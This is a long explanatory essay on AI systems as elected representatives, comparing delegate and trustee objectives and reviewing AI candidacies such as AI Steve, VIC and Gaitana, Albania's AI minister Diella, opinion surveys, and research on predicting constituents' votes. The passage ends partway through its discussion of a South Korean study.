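# AI systems as elected representatives: what they should pursue, and how re-election fits with the public interest

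## What a representative does and what an objective would have to say

An elected representative votes in a legislature on behalf of the people of a district. An AI representative is an AI system that decides those votes, whether it holds the seat itself or a human casts the votes it chooses. Even a single vote raises two older problems: the question in political theory of whether representatives should follow their voters' opinions or their own judgment, and the engineering problem of stating a goal precisely enough for a machine to act on it.

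On 11 September 2026 the British House of Commons rejected, by 286 votes to 270, a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales seek help to end their lives (Los Angeles Times, *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, 2026). The bill covered people with fewer than six months to live and required two doctors and an expert panel to approve each application. The government stayed neutral, so MPs had no party line to follow. The Commons had passed an almost identical bill in 2025 with a majority of 23.

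If an AI system had held one of those seats, the bill's text and the medical evidence would not have settled its vote, because MPs had both and still disagreed about what should count. Hansard (2025), the official record of debates, shows how much their grounds differed when the earlier bill came up in June 2025. David Smith, who voted against, spoke of benefits to constituents and to the country at large. Gavin Robinson said that he and his Democratic Unionist colleagues would oppose the bill out of a "common but personal faith". Beccy Cooper, a public health doctor, asked which population the legislation was for, and answered that it was for people close to death. Kevin McKenna, a former intensive care nurse, wanted the choice to exist for himself as well as for others. Christian Today's *MPs vote against assisted suicide in 'victory for hope, compassion and life'* quotes Janet Daby, who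 had voted for the 2025 bill but could not do so again by September 2026 because her conscience "was not at peace". An AI system would need to be instructed to vote on one of these grounds, or some mixture of them.

### Delegate and trustee

The standard text on the choice is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave on 3 November 1774 after winning one of the city's two seats. His fellow member had just told the voters that their instructions should bind him. Burke refused to promise the same. He said that voters' wishes "ought to have great weight", but that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his industry, and betrays them if he sacrifices that judgment to their opinion.

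Burke had two independent arguments for this. First, voters who issue binding instructions decide before the discussion, perhaps three hundred miles from the people who hear it. Second, he saw Parliament as an assembly "of one nation, with one interest, that of the whole", so the member for Bristol should not seek something for Bristol that plainly harms everybody else. He lost the seat at the next election, as Simon Griffiths recalls in *Free votes*, an essay for the Constitution Society.

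Burke rejected the kind of representative that political theorists call a delegate, which votes as its constituents would. He defended the kind they call a trustee, which votes for what it judges to be in its constituents' interest, even against their stated opinion.

An MP at Westminster can act as a delegate on a single vote. Before the Commons first voted on the earlier of the two assisted dying bills, in November 2024, Rupert Lowe, the MP for Great Yarmouth, polled his constituents online and said he would vote as they told him, whatever his own views. The Great Yarmouth Mercury reports that 1,181 verified residents took part, with 892 in favour and 289 against. The constituency has 73,317 electors, according to UK Parliament's *Great Yarmouth* page, so about 1.6% of them took part.

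A proper opinion poll would reach the silent majority, but its result would still depend on the question asked. The campaign group Dignity in Dying commissioned a poll of 10,897 people from the pollster Opinium in February 2024. The poll estimated opinion in each constituency statistically from a national sample, as the group's *Public opinion* page explains. *Every single constituency in Great Britain supports assisted dying*, also from Dignity in Dying, reports that a majority in every constituency supported legalising assisted dying. A rival poll by the Whitestone Institute asked about a law "pushed through without sufficient scrutiny", or without the approval of both Houses. According to The Bridgehead, a partisan site, more voters wanted their MP to oppose such a law than to support it in every constituency the poll modelled. The second question is loaded, but a machine still couldn't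 carry out the instruction to "follow the constituency" without knowing which question to put to the constituency.

The trustee model has a different weakness. Hanna Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, observes that Burke treated interest as something with an "objective, impersonal, unattached reality". If people's interests are facts of that kind, an expert, or in principle a machine, could discover them without asking anyone. If they depend partly on what people want, neither could. In Pitkin's own view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes it, a representative must act independently, yet the people represented must in some sense be acting through it. What it does must be in their interest, and they must not normally have cause to object to what it does in their name. This is a sensible standard for judging a representative's whole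 career, but it helps less with a single vote on which people's interests and opinions conflict.

In a 2009 analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, Andrew Rehfeld divided the distinction between trustees and delegates into three questions: whether a lawmaker aims at the good of all or of a part, whether it relies on its own judgment or someone else's, and how far it responds to sanctions, usually the prospect of losing the next election. Burke's trustee aims at the good of the whole nation, relies on its own judgment and accepts electoral defeat. An AI representative need not combine the three answers in this way. A designer could build one that uses its own judgment but serves only Bristol, Burke's constituency, or one that follows the nation's opinion and ignores Bristol's.

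### Voters as principals

Rehfeld's question about sanctions raises what economists and political scientists call the principal-agent problem. A principal is a person or group that authorises an agent, here the representative, to act on its behalf. The agent may have its own aims and usually knows things about the work that the principal cannot check. Voters see how their MP voted, for example, but rarely what the MP knew or what a colleague offered in return.

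According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two remedies. Under the sanctions model, principals assume that the agent's interests conflict with theirs, so they watch it, reward good behaviour and punish bad. Under the selection model, they put their effort into choosing an agent that already wants what they want, and afterwards mainly expect it to explain itself. Mansbridge thinks real systems always mix the two, but would put selection at the core, partly because sanctions often fail.

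Selection works well for an AI representative because voters or officials could read its instructions and test it on old bills before it took a seat. Sanctions work badly, since the threat of defeat changes an AI's votes only if its instructions give some weight to re-election, or if the people who maintain it rewrite them after a loss. The company that trains and maintains the system may also have aims that no voter chose.

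Most representatives also have several principals at once. On assisted dying, a Labour MP could act for the constituency, the nation or the party. LabourList's *More than half of Labour members backed assisted dying bill, poll reveals* (2026) reports that 56% of the party members polled backed both the principle and the 2025 bill, 18% opposed both, and 16% backed the principle but not the bill. A delegate of the party would have to decide how to treat the members who backed only the principle.

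### Which parts of the job an objective covers

Voting is one part of a representative's work. According to TheyWorkForYou, a site that tracks MPs, they "debate and vote on new laws, review existing laws, and question the Government", and help local people with individual problems. Representatives also bargain and draft before a vote and explain their decisions afterwards, so the job has six parts: voting, bargaining, drafting, scrutiny, casework and answering for decisions.

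An instruction about how to vote applies to only some of a representative's other work. Drafting legislation is the part closest to voting. While the 2025 assisted dying bill was in committee, MPs replaced approval by a judge with approval by a panel. McKenna thought the panel matched good clinical practice; Robinson complained that 61 members had asked for judicial involvement and no longer had it. A system that only counts constituents for and against assisted dying has no basis for choosing between a judge and a panel, but one that estimates how each version would affect people could at least try. The same is true of bargaining, where the system would also have to predict how other members would respond to an offer.

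Scrutiny is harder to fit into an objective, because a good question to a minister is valuable for what it uncovers, and nobody knows that beforehand. In casework, one resident needs a benefit paid or a visa traced, and the majority's opinion has no bearing on it. A representative must also answer for decisions, and a score is a poor explanation. In *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, a review of research on AI and representation, Yuval Rymon (2025) says that people must be able to hold someone responsible for a decision and to hear reasons they can contest. He adds that a human who supplies reasons afterwards, without understanding how the algorithm reached its answer, only appears to justify the decision.

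### What an objective is

An objective is the stated quantity or rule a representative uses to score its options, and the representative takes the option with the highest score. In a Commons vote, the options are to vote aye, vote no or stay away. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, stayed away from a vote in September 2026 so as not to "unduly influence the debate". Delegates and trustees can both have objectives. A delegate's might score an option by how many constituents favour it, and a trustee's by how much good it would do them.

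Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, wrote a trustee's objective out in full for language models. For a given voter and policy, the model estimates how well off the voter would be on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods, if the vote is yes and again if it is no. The rule then adds up each set of six numbers:

$$U(\alpha) = u_0 + \alpha u_1 + \alpha^2 u_2 + \alpha^3 u_3 + \alpha^4 u_4 + \alpha^5 u_5$$

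Here $u_0$ is the estimate for the first five years, $u_5$ is the estimate for the last five, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the later periods count. The model votes yes if the total for yes is higher, and no otherwise.

The choice of $\alpha$ can decide the vote. In an invented example, a yes is worth 40 in the first period and 70 in each of the other five, and a no is worth 60 in all six. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the totals are about 108 for yes and 118 for no, so the vote is no. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, they are about 298 and 281, so the vote is yes, even though the estimates of what the policy will do are the same. The vote switches at an $\alpha$ of about 0.71, and a designer cannot determine from medical or economic evidence whether $\alpha$ should be above or below that value.

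Anyone who sets an objective for a representative has to make four choices, and one of them is the period it covers. The period matters whether the objective is based on voters' opinions or their welfare. For example, a delegate may follow what voters think today or what they will reward at the next election. Mansbridge calls the second approach anticipatory representation.

An objective also has to specify whose welfare or opinion counts. The assisted dying bill applied to England and Wales, but MPs from the whole United Kingdom could vote on it, including Robinson, who represents Belfast East in Northern Ireland. An AI in his seat would have found very little at stake if it counted only its constituents' welfare, but as much as any other member if it counted the public interest, meaning the welfare of everyone a decision affects.

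An objective must also specify how much weight each outcome gets. Cooper described a precautionary principle of letting people choose, provided that the risk of harm is small. Putting this principle into an objective requires a number, or something that works like one, for how many patients spared a painful death balance one person whose relatives press them into dying early. Different formulas for adding up welfare weigh these outcomes differently, and some designs also put a weight on the chance of re-election.

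A limit rules out an option before the system scores any of them, whereas a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any weighted concern. A designer might forbid support for any bill that lacks an independent check for coercion, or require the system to abstain when its estimates are too uncertain to rank the options. The abstention rule would have mattered here. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and cancer surgeon, told the Commons that he is wrong as often as he is right when he judges whether a patient has six months to live.

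Rymon reports a serious objection. Algorithmic decision systems work well when their objectives are unambiguous and stable and similar cases recur, but moral questions such as abortion meet neither condition, because they set incompatible values against each other. No calculation can settle such a conflict, but a machine can still vote on it. Whoever writes the machine's objective has then settled the matter beforehand by deciding what goes into the score, so Rymon places the political power with the people who design the measures.

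### The written rule and the trained model

Knowing a trained model's written objective is not enough to predict how it will vote. An ordinary program follows the rules written into it, but a language model's behaviour comes from training on text and later adjustment, so an instruction is only one influence on what it does. Every model also has default positions on many policies, which it gives when nobody has asked it to represent anyone.

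Fulay and colleagues measured how much a model's default positions influence its votes as a trustee. They generated profiles of 100 imaginary Americans and ran four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Each model first acted as a delegate, predicting how the person would vote, and then as a trustee, using either the sum above or a simpler split between short-term and long-term welfare. On policies where experts have no settled view, GPT-4o's votes matched its own default position 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee that gave heavy weight to the long term. Claude Sonnet's rate rose from 57% to 72%. For profiles of Republican voters, averaged across the models, the rate rose from 19% to nearly 62%.

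The rule only compares totals, and the model estimates the numbers that go into them, so a leaning can enter through those estimates even when the system follows its objective exactly. The experiment used simulated people and models that are now several generations old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but a leaning can enter this way regardless. To know how an AI representative would vote, people have to test it on bills as well as read its objective.

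### Four arrangements and five positions

How much such a gap matters depends on how the model's output becomes a vote. If the AI only advises, a human member can reject its recommendation and is accountable for the result. A human could instead hold the seat but promise to vote as an AI chooses, as the man behind the candidate "AI Steve" offered to do in Britain's 2024 general election. An AI could also hold the seat itself. Or each citizen could have a personal agent, an AI system that speaks or votes for that person. This would require an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision.

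In practice, an AI that advises an MP can differ little from an AI whose votes a human casts. Rymon describes automation bias, the tendency of people to approve what a machine recommends, and the loss of skill that follows when they do so for long. An MP who accepts every recommendation has handed the seat's votes to the AI without telling the electors.

People hold five positions on AI representatives. Some would have an AI representative follow the majority of its constituents, since the seat is theirs. Others would have it vote for what it judges to be in their interests, even when most of them disagree. A third group would make re-election the AI's objective, so that voters keep some control over a system whose judgment they cannot inspect. A fourth would give every citizen a personal AI agent and use an aggregation rule to make the decision. The fifth group thinks no AI should hold an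 elected seat, whatever its objective, because voters are entitled to a person who answers to them.

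## AI candidates, an AI minister and public support for them

Since 2017, people in at least seven countries have put AI systems forward for elected office. None of the systems has won, and wherever one reached the ballot, the legal candidate was a human who promised to be guided by it. In September 2025, Albania appointed an AI system to a cabinet post.

### The first candidacies

The New Zealand entrepreneur Nick Gerritsen presented a chatbot called SAM in November 2017. He had developed it with Walter Langelaar, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and the software company Touch Tech. SAM talked to people on social media. Its makers wanted it to represent the views of New Zealanders in general, which is roughly a delegate's objective with the whole nation as principal. The makers spoke of entering SAM in the 2020 general election, but it never stood and never decided anything.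 The project became Parker Politics in 2023.

Supporters of Alisa, the voice assistant of the technology company Yandex, nominated it online for Russia's 2018 presidential election. Alisa was not on the ballot, which listed eight people, so the accounts that credit it with a large share of the vote are wrong.

Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in April 2018 with a humanoid robot as the face of his campaign. He proposed that an AI collect and evaluate residents' requests, which takes judgment as well as counting. He came third with about 4,000 votes, so nobody found out how the AI would have ranked the requests or what Matsuda would have done when he disagreed with it.

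The artist and philosopher Asker Bryld Staunæs founded Denmark's Synthetic Party in May 2022 to represent the roughly 20% of Danes who do not vote. Because non-voters leave no voting record of what they want, the party trained its chatbot, Leader Lars, on texts that Danish fringe parties had published since 1970. Non-voters may not share those parties' views, however. A new party needed about 20,000 signatures to enter the general election of November 2022, and the Synthetic Party collected only a handful, so it could not run. It has continued as an art and research project. In 2025 it hosted a summit of AI parties at an art gallery in Aarhus, where the delegations adopted a joint resolution.

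### AI Steve and VIC

In Britain, Steve Endacott, a businessman who chairs the AI company Neural Voice, stood in Brighton Pavilion at the general election of 4 July 2024 as the human behind an avatar called AI Steve. Residents could talk to the avatar at any hour, and NDTV reports that it could handle up to 10,000 conversations at once. *'AI Steve' stands as MP candidate for Brighton Pavilion* (ITV News, 2024) reports that Endacott also planned to use the system to create policies. Constituents would then propose and vote on what their MP should do. The Conversation explains that Endacott would sit in Parliament in person and take forward any action that more than 50% voted for.

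On paper, the software decided nothing, and the human was a delegate who had given up his own discretion. But a system that turns thousands of conversations into a short list of proposals has much influence over the result, because it determines which questions people vote on and how they are worded. The two polls on assisted dying showed how much the wording can matter.

The threshold also applied only to those who voted, and as The Conversation describes the rule, there was no minimum turnout. Brighton Pavilion had 74,786 electors, and if 101 of them had voted on a minor bill, 51 could have decided the MP's vote.

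The campaign called itself Smarter UK, but the official record lists the candidate as "AI, Steve", an independent. He won 179 of 52,363 valid votes, or 0.3%, and finished last of eight, according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*. The Monster Raving Loony Party, a long-running joke party, won 257. Endacott had won more votes under his own name in 2022, when he took 487 as a Conservative in a single Rochdale council ward, although he also finished last there, according to Who Can I Vote For?'s *AI Steve*.

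This result is weak evidence about the procedure. The Greens held the seat with 55% of the vote, and The Conversation had noted beforehand that only Labour looked able to challenge them. Few independents without a local following do well against a party in that position, whether or not they use an avatar.

In the same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, with a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's ChatGPT. He called it VIC, for "virtual integrated citizen". Miller would have been the human face of the office and acted on the chatbot's decisions. He promoted VIC on the quality of its own judgment and offered no rule like Endacott's 50%, which makes VIC closer to a trustee than a delegate.

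OpenAI cut off Miller's access during the campaign, saying he had broken its rules by using the service to persuade voters. He received a few hundred votes in the August primary and lost. If Cheyenne had elected a mayor who relied on VIC, a company in another state could have removed the city's decision-maker, whatever its objectives, by closing an account without voters having a say.

### Gaitana

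The most detailed scheme so far was Gaitana, an avatar with blue skin and a synthetic voice, which appeared on the ballot in Colombia's legislative elections of 8 March 2026 under the initials "IA", Spanish for AI. El Dínamo's *Una candidata creada con IA en Colombia busca un escaño indígena* (2026) reported before the vote that it was seeking seats reserved for Indigenous peoples. Carlos Redondo, a Zenú mechatronics engineer who created the system with a group of young enthusiasts, stood with it for the Senate, and Alba Luz Rincón, an Embera-Katío sociologist, stood with it for the House of Representatives.

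Redondo explains the procedure in LiFO's *Ψηφίζοντας αλγόριθμο στην Κολομβία* (2026), a Greek article that draws on the news agency AFP. When a bill arrives, Gaitana condenses it, turning 200 pages into five infographics, and sends them to a community of more than 10,000 people. They give their opinions, and the position that wins 50% plus one vote "will be the member's vote" in the full chamber, he says. He presents the rule as a digital version of a Zenú custom in which an elder goes from house to house seeking consensus. But a bare majority is a much weaker requirement than consensus, and the elder can come back with a changed proposal.

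Redondo's co-founder, Natalia Aase, described a looser system. *Gaitana IA* (Acosta, 2026) reports her account, in which users debate an initiative until they reach a collective consensus and the people in the seats then "decide the direction of the proposed laws". This gives the human members quite a lot of discretion, whereas Redondo's version gives them none. A voter could not have known which version they were choosing. Aase also said that at least 100 people had to approve each decision, and that this protected the system from corruption because nobody can manipulate a hundred people without knowing who they are.

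When AFP raised the possibility of organised sabotage, Redondo said the members would have to respect whatever the platform decided, but that it would take some 6,000 people to subvert it. That figure holds only if nearly everyone registered takes part. If 1,000 people respond to a bill on fishing permits, 501 of them can decide it, and a fishing company could plausibly recruit that many.

A more basic problem is that a member bound by the platform would have followed a majority of its users, which was not necessarily a majority of the people for whom the seat exists. Colombia reserves these seats so that Indigenous peoples have a voice in Congress, yet Acosta writes that Colombian citizens could sign up through a link. In La República's *Podemos llegar al mundo* (2026), Redondo conceded that the users were mainly of middle or high socio-economic status, and that his team had failed to reach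 communities with lower incomes or poor access to technology.

Gaitana won fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2% of the total for the Indigenous seat, according to Acosta. Redondo told La República that Gaitana had led in voting intentions before it finished fourth. He blamed negative propaganda and established politicians who did not want the tool to watch them. He had no firm plans for the local elections due in two years, but was offering the code to universities.

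He also said Gaitana had helped with drafting, a use the other campaigns barely mentioned. A university had asked to use it with a community of transgender sex workers in Bogotá who had disputes among themselves and problems with their identity documents. He said the tool helped them reach agreements, which would have become bills if he had won. This is only his word, but helping a small group agree on a text is a more modest task than casting a senator's votes, and it can be done without holding a seat.

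### Who may stand

The Registraduría, which organises Colombia's elections, told AFP that Gaitana was legally a human candidate campaigning through an AI platform, El Dínamo reports. According to LiFO, an avatar cannot register as a candidate, so the National Electoral Council allowed Redondo and a second person to take the seats and apply the decisions Gaitana produced.

An AI program also cannot stand for the House of Commons. Candidates must be at least 18 and British or Irish citizens, according to Electoral Commission guidance cited by Euronews (2024), and a program cannot meet these requirements. In Wyoming, Secretary of State Chuck Gray objected to VIC in June 2024 because a candidate there must be a qualified elector, and therefore a person. Miller, who was a qualified elector, stayed on the ballot.

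These rules bar software from holding a seat, but they do not govern how a human member decides. A legislature would have to change its electoral law before an AI could hold a seat, whereas a human who promises to cast the votes an AI chooses can stand today. The law does not make that human keep the promise, either. If Endacott had won and then ignored his constituents' 50%, he would have faced the voters at the next election, not a court. Colombia's constitution arguably discourages such promises, since Article 133 requires members of elected bodies to act with regard to justice and the common good, and a member who must follow 50% plus one of a platform's users cannot do that when the users are wrong.

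### Diella, an appointed minister

Electoral rules did not block Diella, Albania's AI minister, because it did not have to stand for election. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government portal where people apply for official documents. *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Edi Rama unveiled it on 11 September 2025 as a member of his new cabinet with oversight of all public procurement, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Parliament approved the cabinet a week later, at a session where a recorded video showed Diella's avatar, in traditional Albanian dress, saying that it had no personal ambitions or interests.

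The claimed objective was therefore only to award contracts on merit and take no bribes. That is easier to specify than the public interest, and procurement suits an algorithm better than a conscience vote does because it involves repeated, similar cases. If an AI can do any part of a politician's work, procurement would be a sensible place to begin.

Diella's actual role in decisions is much less clear. According to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, Rama said the government was delegating only the rapid processing of data to it, not final decisions. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, AlgorithmWatch thought it likely that the software would at least partly decide which bids won, but noted that the government had not published how it would work. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW there was no public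 evidence of an autonomous decision-maker.

A year after its appointment, Diella seems to decide nothing yet. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, in Uruguay's El País, reports that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, a group of journalists, concluded in September 2026 that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Diella has no staff, building or budget of its own. The government has not named a person who is legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

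Prosecutors have been investigating the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In December 2025 they put the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. Neither had been formally charged when The New York Times reported on the case in January 2026, according to Koha. By September, El País described Karçanaj as charged. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors say that AKSHI officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The bribes allegedly included wine boxes full of cash, and the authorities have frozen assets worth more than €40 million.

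The most alarming allegation concerns Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur whose company had complained about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. According to 24-ore's *OCCRP*, which relays an August 2026 investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, men in a car with a police siren seized him in August 2025. He says they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. Prosecutors suspect that the group behind the tenders arranged the abduction.

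None of this shows that Diella itself went wrong. No court has convicted anyone, the contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders, and El País found no sign that anyone had used the platform for fraud. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) points out that a story about the AI minister being caught stealing came from a Croatian satirical website, and that the speaker of Russia's lower house repeated it as fact at a meeting Vladimir Putin attended.

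The case undercuts the argument for appointing it. Rama reasoned that software has no cousins to favour and no fear of reprisals, which is true, but the people who write its specifications and feed it data may have both. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told the *New York Times* that the developers could in principle have set the system to let dubious contracts through or to give the government unreliable data. He was also somewhat encouraged that the government had not interfered with the investigation, according to Alfapress's report of the *New York Times* article. An AI representative in a legislature would depend on its maintainers in the same way, and its errors would be harder to spot because there would be no losing bidder with a reason to complain, as there is after a rigged tender.

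### What the opinion surveys measure

The candidacies drew very few votes, but surveys have found much wider support for the idea of AI in government. The best-known surveys come from the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain. For its *European Tech Insights 2019*, the centre asked about 2,500 adults in several European countries whether they would let an AI make important decisions about running their country. A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour.

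In 2021 it instead asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour, as were about 75% of the respondents in China, while 60% of those in the United States were against. Within Europe, 66% of respondents in Spain were in favour and 69% of those in Britain were against.

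The centre changed both the question and the list of countries, so these figures do not show that European support doubled in two years. The national figures are also rough. If the 2021 sample was divided evenly, each country had about 250 respondents, which gives a margin of error of around six percentage points even if the sample was random. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap between Spain and Britain, but it could easily have made a European minority appear as a 51% majority.

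The wording of the 2021 question is a bigger problem because it combines two proposals. The first, having fewer politicians, is popular with people who have no interest in AI. Someone who thinks parliament is too large and expensive might say yes and hardly notice the second. The centre linked its 2019 result to growing mistrust of governments and politicians at the time of Brexit. If that is right, the answers partly measure how people feel about their current representatives. The Chinese figure is particularly hard to compare with the others. Members of China's national legislature do not win their seats in competitive popular elections, so respondents there were comparing the AI with a different kind of politician.

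Neither question specified what the AI would pursue. Respondents who imagined a delegate and those who imagined a trustee would both count as in favour, even though they would often disagree about how it should vote on contested bills. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so most respondents had never had a long conversation with an AI system or read about one that broke its instructions.

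The election results are also an imperfect measure of support. A Brighton voter who liked the idea of an AI representative had to give up a vote for the Greens or Labour to say so, and had to trust Endacott in particular. A better survey would offer one group of respondents only a smaller parliament, a second group the same cut with the seats going to an AI that follows its constituents' majority, and a third group the same cut with the seats going to an AI that uses its own judgment. Comparing the first group's answers with the other two would show how much of the support is for the AI, and comparing the second with the third would show which objective people had in mind.

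## The case for an AI that follows its constituents' majority

Researchers who study AI representation have mostly built delegates. Fulay and colleagues point out that these researchers usually score a system by how well its answers match people's survey answers, so a system with a perfect score would vote exactly as those people would. In a parliament, an AI delegate would estimate what most of its constituents want on each bill and vote that way.

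Human delegates have reasons to depart from their constituents' majority view. An MP who hopes to become a minister has to please the party leadership, and in many countries a candidate has to please donors. An AI system has no career to advance or campaign to fund, although the people who maintain it may have both. MPs' offices also lack the time to poll constituents on every vote. Rupert Lowe polled Great Yarmouth on assisted dying, but the Commons can vote hundreds of times in a session. An AI system could poll every elector on every bill.

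An AI delegate would also be easier to check than a human who claims to know what the constituency wants. If it published its polling question and its estimate of opinion before each vote, anyone could compare the estimate with the official record of how it voted, and a newspaper that distrusted the estimate could commission its own poll. A trustee would be harder to check because there is no published figure for what it should have judged. This is probably the best argument for this kind of delegate, since voters could catch it voting against the majority without understanding how it works.

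Elections reveal little about what people want on a particular bill. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) describe parties as offering bundles of proposals. A voter has to accept a whole bundle, including the parts they dislike, and the available bundles may not suit everyone as well as others might. A delegate that consults people on each bill lets them support some of a party's proposals and reject others.

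A theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952 also supports following the majority. As Miller (2015) explains in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that counts every voter equally, treats both options alike, breaks any tie as soon as one person changes their vote, and never makes a winning option lose because it gained support. Most votes in a legislature are a choice between yes and no, so anyone who wants the delegate to add up opinion differently has to give up one of these conditions.

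### The choices inside the rule

Written as an objective, the position is short: vote yes if the estimated share of constituents in favour exceeds one half. In symbols, the delegate votes yes if

$$\hat{p} > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated share. A programmer could not run this without making several further decisions, any of which can change the vote.

An AI that follows its constituents' majority has to settle whether to count all of them or only those who respond. In Lowe's poll, 76% of respondents favoured assisted dying, but those 892 supporters were 1.2% of the electorate. Miller distinguishes simple majority rule, which compares the people for and against, from absolute majority rule, which requires more than half of everybody. Under absolute majority rule, a delegate that relied on polls like Lowe's would vote against almost every bill. The rule also needs a definition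 of "everybody", because children and many foreign residents live under the laws but cannot vote.

The designer also has to choose between raw opinion and opinion weighted by turnout. In an invented constituency, half the adults are over 50. A bill is favoured by 62% of the older half and 36% of the younger half, so raw support is 49% and the delegate votes no. But if 75% of the older half and 45% of the younger half usually vote in elections, support among likely voters is 52%, and a delegate that weights by turnout votes yes. Arguably, people who stay at home have left the decision to others, but the bill still binds them, and a machine that can ask everyone has less excuse for ignoring them.

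When opinion is near 50%, the delegate often cannot tell which side has the majority. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. To reduce this to one point in a constituency the size of Great Yarmouth, about 8,500 people would have to answer on every close bill, seven times as many as the 1,181 who answered Lowe. The delegate could abstain when the result is within the margin, but then the constituency would have no vote on the bills that divide it most evenly. It could keep the existing law unless support is clearly above half, but Miller notes that breaking ties in favour of the status quo no longer treats the two options alike. Giving one person a casting vote would give that person more say than other voters. It seems most faithful for a delegate to vote with the estimate, however thin the lead, because the estimate will sometimes be wrong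 by chance but will not favour either side.

Somebody also has to word the question, or leave the wording to software, as AI Steve would have done. The rival polls on assisted dying showed that a loaded phrase can change people's answers. The delegate could just ask constituents whether to vote for the bill, but most people would need a summary first, and the summary can be loaded too. In Britain, the Electoral Commission assesses the wording of referendum questions. A similar body could assess an AI delegate's questions, although it could hardly test hundreds a year with the same care.

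### Asking people and predicting their answers

The direct way to learn what people think is to ask them. In *Satire*, a humorous column for Fortune, Negrin and VanderMey (2017) proposed a member of Congress who puts a poll on a website for every bill and votes with the result. When an imaginary critic objects that members of Congress also question company executives, they propose another poll to decide what to ask the executives. But people tire of polls, and those who keep answering tend to be the ones who care most about politics, so a delegate that asked everyone about everything would soon be hearing from an unrepresentative minority.

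The alternative is for a model to learn from the answers some people have given and predict what others would say. Gudiño and colleagues tested this with data from Brazucracia, a website where volunteers chose which of two policies they preferred during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. In total, 267 people made 8,719 choices.

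The researchers fine-tuned six language models, adjusting part of each by training it further on the choices of half the participants. The training text also described each person, including age, sex, education, location and political orientation. Each model then predicted the other half's choices from such descriptions alone. Meta's LLaMA-2 7B was right 76.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, Mistral 7B 69.4% and Falcon 7B 69.3%. Guessing would give 50%, and BERT, an older and smaller model included as a benchmark, did no better.

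*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports a study that compared six models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always back their own side's programme. The models were more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's policies, for example, every model predicted at least 80% of the choices, against 71% for the bundle rule. The models also predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two policies from the same programme, where knowing a person's side doesn't help. These results support the argument against bundles, because they show that people's views depart from their party's programme in ways that a model can partly learn.

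A delegate needs to know the constituency's overall preferences more than any one person's. The researchers scored each policy by the share of its pairings that it won, and compared the scores from small samples with those from all 267 people. A 5% sample, or about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding a model's predictions raised this to roughly 75%. For a 25% sample, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points, so they helped most when there were few real answers.

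Accuracy on individuals is still a poor guide to whether the delegate will find the right majority. Suppose that a share $p$ of constituents favours a bill, and that the model correctly identifies a share $a$ of the supporters and a share $b$ of the opponents. Its estimate will be

$$\hat{p} = ap + (1-b)(1-p)$$

If the model correctly predicts the views of 77% of supporters and 77% of opponents, and true support is 55%, it estimates support at about 53%, which is too low but still a majority. If it is right about 80% of supporters and 70% of opponents, and true support is 41%, it estimates support at 50.5%. The delegate then votes for a bill that 59% of its constituents oppose, even though the model is right about 74% of all constituents.

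Lopsided errors like these are a real possibility. All six models predicted the choices of left-wing participants better than those of conservatives and centrists, and did better for university graduates than for people without degrees. Some predictions also changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies. A designer can correct the estimate by measuring $a$ and $b$ on a real sample, but that still requires asking people about the bill.

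The Brazilian participants were volunteers, and the models are several generations old, but a South Korean study from September 2026 suggests that newer models alone don't solve the problem. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. They gave each model a description of a person and asked it to respond as that person would, without fine-tuning it on anyone's answers.

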